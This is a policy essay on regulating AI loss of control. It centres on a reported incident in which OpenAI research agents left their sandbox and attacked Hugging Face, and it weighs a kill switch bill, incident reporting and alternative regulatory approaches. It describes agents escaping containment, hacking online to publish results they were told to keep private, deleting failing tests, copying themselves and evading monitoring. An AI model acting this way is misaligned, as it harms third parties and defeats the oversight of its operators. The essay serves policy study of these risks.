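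On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Otherwise, he would have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position, since House Democrats will hold the majority and have elected him chair of their caucus. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes interest in kill switches from both parties but says divided government makes the timing of any law uncertain.

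The bill fits the Hugging Face attack badly. A covered incident has to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test. Lieu could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reasonably argue that the exclusion applied. Most of the agents also ran on a model that OpenAI had not offered to anyone.

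Read literally, the revenue test also exempts a new model until at least the January after its release, because the model earned nothing in the previous calendar year. The newest models are often the ones a regulator would most want to be able to stop. The Secretary could close this gap when updating the definitions, which the bill requires every year.

The bill is too broad in another respect. Its definition of loss of control includes any case in which a covered system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This arguably covers a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its program appear to work. If agents did this in one of every 10,000 jobs, a company whose agents do 10 million jobs a day would have to report 1,000 incidents daily.

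Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) describes concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. But the bill's published draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so it was probably not a response. This may also explain why the bill fits the attack so poorly.

### What a shutdown order could stop

If a model runs only in its developer's data centres, the developer can stop every agent that uses it, including those on customers' computers. The main problem with a federal order to do so is speed. Hugging Face had shut out the July attackers a week before OpenAI realised whose agents they were, so an order would have come too late. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason it was "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to deal with an intrusion immediately.

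He is probably right about orders, but the duty to maintain a working switch could still be valuable, because the company can use it without waiting for the government. The company should also have to practise using it. RTS 6 requires trading firms to test their shutdown arrangements every year and to be able to shut down without disrupting the market. Even the 30 minutes that OpenAI now gives its staff to check a serious alert can be a long time. At its average rate, Knight's faulty system would have sent about 2.7 million orders in that time.

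A shutdown does much more harm when it affects thousands of customers' agents. A prompt worm might, for example, infect 1,000 of the million agents running on one model. If the company's detector catches 95% of infected agents but also flags 1% of healthy ones, suspending every flagged agent would stop 950 infected agents and 9,990 healthy ones. The 50 infected agents still running could grow to more than 1,000 if their number doubled five times. Stopping the whole model would halt all 1,000 infected agents, but also 999,000 healthy ones, some of them perhaps in hospitals.

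The bill directs the Secretary to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, switching off one of its abilities or moving essential services to an earlier version. But an earlier version might also follow the worm's instructions. Many products also switch automatically to another company's model when their usual one stops responding, so an order to one provider may just move the infected agents to a competitor's model.

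Companies that operate agents therefore need to be able to shut them off themselves. ESMA expects a trading firm to be able to suspend an outsourced program without the supplier's consent. A shop that uses an AI agent should likewise be able to cut off the agent's email and payment accounts, whoever made the model. This would stop a misbehaving agent without affecting other companies' agents.

A shutdown order to the developer achieves almost nothing against copies running elsewhere, because the developer cannot turn off copies made from stolen or published weights. The government would need to reach the cloud companies and the owners of infected machines, many of them abroad. But the bill treats a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as loss of control, which might allow an order before the first copy leaves the developer's systems.

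### Reporting near misses

Regulators could learn a lot from cases in which an agent got past one barrier and did no harm. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticise the definition of a critical incident shared by the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Under this definition, an event that injured nobody counts only if it involved deception and showed a greater catastrophic risk. Often only an investigation could establish this, but the report is meant to let the government decide whether to investigate.

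Covino and colleagues would like Congress to ask AI companies questions that suggest a clearer trigger for reporting. A company would report whenever an agent left its sandbox, gained access to a system or login it had not been given, evaded monitoring, or changed its own permissions. The company would not have to decide what the agent intended. OpenAI's agents met the first condition by leaving their sandbox in May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

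This trigger would produce many reports, most of them routine. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could file some reports periodically and combine or anonymise them. In urgent cases, a company could send a short notice immediately and a full account after containing the problem. Arnold and Llerena also want the government to keep trade secrets confidential. Anonymous totals would make companies more willing to report, but they would hide repeated accidents at the same company, so the regulator should at least know the companies' names.

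### An independent investigator

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft crashes in the United States. It can demand documents and testimony, and the airline must preserve the wreckage. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a similar body for AI incidents, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). As far as they know, everyone who examined the July attack did so with OpenAI's consent.

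The proposed body could open an investigation only when an incident met clear triggers, and it could examine only that incident. It would protect some confidential information, and its work would take priority over that of other agencies, so a company would not face several investigations of the same event. The National Transportation Safety Board makes recommendations but can't fine anyone or write regulations. A body investigating AI incidents under the same limits might get franker answers from engineers, but a company could ignore its advice unless a regulator acted on it.

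The duty to preserve evidence would have to start very early, because digital records are easier to lose than physical wreckage. OpenAI had erased its agents' first message board before the attack began. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve a model's weights and activity records only after a shutdown order. A better rule would start at the first serious alert and also cover the agents' instructions, messages and network traffic.

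Investigators could then rerun the same model in a better sandbox and change one thing at a time, which they can't do after a plane crash. For instance, they could give 1,000 groups of agents the original impossible tasks and another 1,000 groups tasks they could solve, then count how many in each set tried to break out. The model might recognise the reconstruction and behave differently, and its developer might have to supply expensive computing power. But the results could help to settle how much of an accident came from the model and how much from the way the company used it.

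## Should regulators target something else instead?

Many critics of capability rules reason that if investigators trace an accident to how a company ran its tests, the natural remedy is a rule for companies, and the model's capabilities may seem irrelevant. Others accept capability rules but would pick different capabilities, and some would wait until an AI system does harm and then make its developer pay.

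### Weapons and hacking

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives four examples of capabilities that could justify special rules for the most advanced models: helping a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, spreading disinformation tailored to each person, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The list doesn't include copying or self-improvement. A regulator might well prefer this list because a poisoning or a cyberattack has obvious victims, while a copy of a model on a rented server does no damage by itself.

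But copying affects whether people can correct the other dangers. If a company learns that its model explains how to make a nerve agent, it can add a filter the same day, but only on machines it controls, not to copies elsewhere. Tests for copying or internet access would never reveal that danger, because a terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only a model that answers questions. A regulator therefore needs to test for dangerous answers as well as for copying and internet access.

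Hacking overlaps much more with the capabilities in question, because it is a step in several routes to copying and internet access:

| Route | Does the system have to break in? |
|---|---|
| Taking its own weights from its developer's servers | Yes, unless it already has access to them |
| Installing a copy on a stranger's machine | Yes, though a badly defended machine takes little skill |
| Renting a server and installing public weights | No |
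| Getting online from a sandbox | Usually, unless it persuades a person to help |
| Going online through an account its operator connected | No |

OpenAI disclosed a second example of the sandbox route in July. An unreleased model had been told to keep its benchmark results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and published them, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

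This overlap matters when a company combines its risk estimates. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its next model can break into well-defended servers, a 90% chance that a model with this skill can also copy itself, and no chance that a model without it can. The chance that the model can copy itself is then 9%, and so is the chance that it can do both. Someone who treated the two abilities as unrelated would multiply 10% by 9% and get 0.9% for both, a tenth of the true figure. A good hacking test therefore provides strong evidence about copying too, but it can't replace a copying test while some ways of copying need no break-in.

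### Long-term planning

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose a ban on building agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. If such an agent aims to maximise its reward and people can withhold that reward, its best plan may be to deceive them or take away their control. Copying itself or going online would only be a means to that end. Cohen and colleagues doubt that tests would uncover the danger in a sufficiently capable agent, so they also propose controls on the resources needed to build one.

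Focusing on planning addresses a more basic source of danger than a list of dangerous skills does, but it is harder to turn into a rule. If testing can't reveal the danger, a regulator must judge a system by how its developer built it or how much computing power that took. Customers also pay for planning, because an agent can't do a week's work without it.

*Position* (2025) suggests targeting the sequences of actions that agents carry out autonomously, which are easier to count. A cap on each agent's actions could still miss a group. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 recorded actions, an average of only 25 each.

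### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues that nobody should build systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence until people can guarantee that the systems are secure. He would allow "Tool AI" that lacks the full combination, such as a self-driving car, which is autonomous but can only drive, or a program that predicts protein shapes, which may be brilliant but only at that task. To prevent the full combination, he proposes tracking computing power, capping it by law and in hardware, and holding developers strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful.

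Aguirre is right that some combinations are worse than their parts. But all three properties come in degrees, and today's personal assistants already have a good deal of each. His rule could also miss a crude system that spreads well. The worm that Guan and colleagues built used a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and few people would call it highly intelligent.

### Uses instead of models

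Supporters of use-based rules would regulate what people do with AI models and let developers experiment freely. A bank that turns down a loan application would have to meet the same standard whichever model it used. This approach makes sense for lending, where the harm comes from a decision that somebody chose to automate.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that regulating how AI is used works badly for loss of control. A model's tendency to deceive people would arise during training, and a customer would be unlikely to detect it. Use-based rules can also cover far too much. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions that materially affect access to jobs or services. On their reading, a company might have needed both just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm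 decides who sees the ad.

Nobody chose to use AI against Hugging Face in the July attack. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute wrote on X that "no one has to misuse an AI for the AI to cause harm", Common Dreams reported.

A use-based law could still cover developers' own work. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) wants safeguards to address risky internal uses as well as public releases. Kwon and Casper (2026) give good reasons for this in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Companies often use versions of a model that comply with any request, and let these versions edit code or start training runs. Outsiders see none of the usual warning signs, such as customer complaints.

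The difficulty is deciding when testing becomes use. California and New York both require companies to review the risks before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. A model may also change a little every day, so no single change seems important enough to trigger a new review.

### Firms instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide whether the law applies based on characteristics of the company. Their sample text covers any developer that spent over $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

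Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A company might let a rival steal a powerful algorithm, or run hundreds of small models together, each below a threshold for computing power. A threshold based on capability gives a company a reason not to run a test if a dangerous result would bring the company under the law.

This is a strong argument about which companies to cover, but Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what those companies must do. A law could cover companies based on their spending and still require them to test their AI systems for self-copying and automated research. Companies would then gain less by avoiding the tests, since the law would cover them anyway.

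A spending threshold tracks the leading companies well, but its main gap is small developers. Like a fixed compute threshold, it exempts increasingly capable models as algorithms improve. It also doesn't cover anyone who downloads a model and releases a worm.

### Paying for harm

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Politico in September that the legal system for cyberattacks already works well and mainly needs enforcing and adapting, according to Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026). The article adds that governments should punish actual harm instead of building policy around speculative catastrophes. An advantage of liability is that nobody has to predict which capability will cause the next accident.

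Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, want investigators to start from managers' decisions. They count 64 days from 26 May, when an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access, to 29 July, when the company found one last version of its research models still running. In their view, talk of rogue agents helps OpenAI by making a series of operational failures look like an unforeseeable event.

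A company shouldn't escape blame because its software surprised it. But what it should have foreseen depends partly on what it knew its agents could do, so capability tests help a victim's lawyers, who can point to a result and ask why the company carried on.

Liability may be enough for ordinary break-ins, since the company can afford to pay for the damage. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards. That assumption fails for a catastrophe and is doubtful when the harm comes from a copy of an AI system that nobody can find.

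### Regulating the door

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, thinks hype about rogue AI leads governments to adopt the wrong rules. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), she argues that OpenAI described its own control failure as proof of how powerful its models were, so its apology also advertised them. Politicians who accept that description then favor a kill switch. The wrong system may be very hard to replace once it is built, as happened with cookie notices on websites.

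She would prefer that Congress adopt mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment, liability to third parties and security standards for internal hacking tests. People can support all of these without believing that models are about to escape human control.

Her list is sensible, and much of it would have helped in July. Her explanation is less complete, because the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to advertise, also announced a serious containment failure this summer, according to LawAI (2026). Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI turned a security failure into publicity, but argues that the implications are real and extend far beyond one company.

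Security standards also depend on capabilities, since a sandbox that held last year's model may not hold a more capable one. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now cuts frontier training off from the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to get out or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach. An inspector checking this would have to ask how good those models are at hacking and at working together.

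### AI as a normal technology

The broadest alternative is for governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor propose this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without becoming anything like a separate species.

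The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that restrictions on models can gain only a few months before others catch up. Governments tried to restrict encryption software and eventually gave up, and encryption now protects online banking. Programs have been far better than people at finding software flaws for years, but free access to them did not ruin computer security because defenders use them too.

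Anderljung and colleagues also start from the fact that models spread quickly, but they reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if nobody can recall a model after release, developers should look for dangers beforehand. They add that new abilities can appear unexpectedly and that it is hard to make safeguards reliable on a widely available model. Both sides can be right, since a few months' delay is worth much more if defenders use the time.

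Resilience is also the best response to small models that can already copy themselves, but it does nothing about a company that automates its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold slowly, and they think people can control advanced AI without giving it the right goals. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both claims.

Their objection is also weaker against some rules than others. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harm that hasn't happened, restricts people who aren't responsible for it, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A ban on every model able to copy itself meets the first two conditions, while a law passed after July that required OpenAI to secure its own hacking tests would meet none of them.

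### One accident under each approach

Suppose an American company that spends $3 billion a year on AI research tests an unreleased model's hacking skills with the safeguards off. Its agents leave the sandbox on Monday. On Thursday they break into a software firm and copy its customer files. Nobody is injured, and the clean-up costs the firm $5 million.

| Approach | When it would first apply | To whom | What it could do |
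|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on copying | Not at all, if no copy starts | Nobody | Nothing |
| Duty to report unauthorised access | Monday, if the company notices | Developer | Bring in help before Thursday |
| Weapons threshold | Not because of this accident | Nobody | Nothing |
| Hacking threshold | Before the test, if earlier results had reached it | Developer | Require a stronger sandbox |
| Ban on long-term planners, or on Aguirre's combination | Before training, if the model qualified | Developer and perhaps its suppliers | Prevent the model from existing |
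| Rules on uses | When internal use begins, if the law covers testing | Developer, as the user | Require a risk review |
| Rules on firms | Once spending passes $1 billion | Developer | Whatever duties the law attaches |
| Liability | After Thursday | Developer | Compensate the software firm |
| Security duties | Before and during the test | Developer | Require a better sandbox and an early stop |
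| Resilience | Before Thursday | The software firm, perhaps with public money | Make the break-in harder |

Only security duties and rules on firms would clearly apply before the test, and rules on firms would help only if they included something like those security duties. The hacking threshold might not apply by then, because the company may be running the test to find out whether the model has reached it. Relying on resilience would leave victims to protect themselves.

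Current American rules would do little about AI systems that a company keeps internal. Federal control applies to releases, according to the Center for American Progress. A 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would ban deployment without compliance, but Kwon and Casper note that the ban wouldn't cover a system kept within the company. They read the EU's AI Act as covering models that a company uses internally, though the Act still exempts testing before that use.

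The answers change if the agents don't break into anything. Suppose they use a company payment card to rent a server on Monday and start an unauthorised copy of the model there. There is no victim to compensate through liability, and the software firm's defences are irrelevant. The limit on copying applies immediately, as does a security duty that covers the weights. If the company instead tells the model to spend the week designing its successor, the copying limit and the security duty may not apply either. A rule on firms would then help only if it covered automated research.
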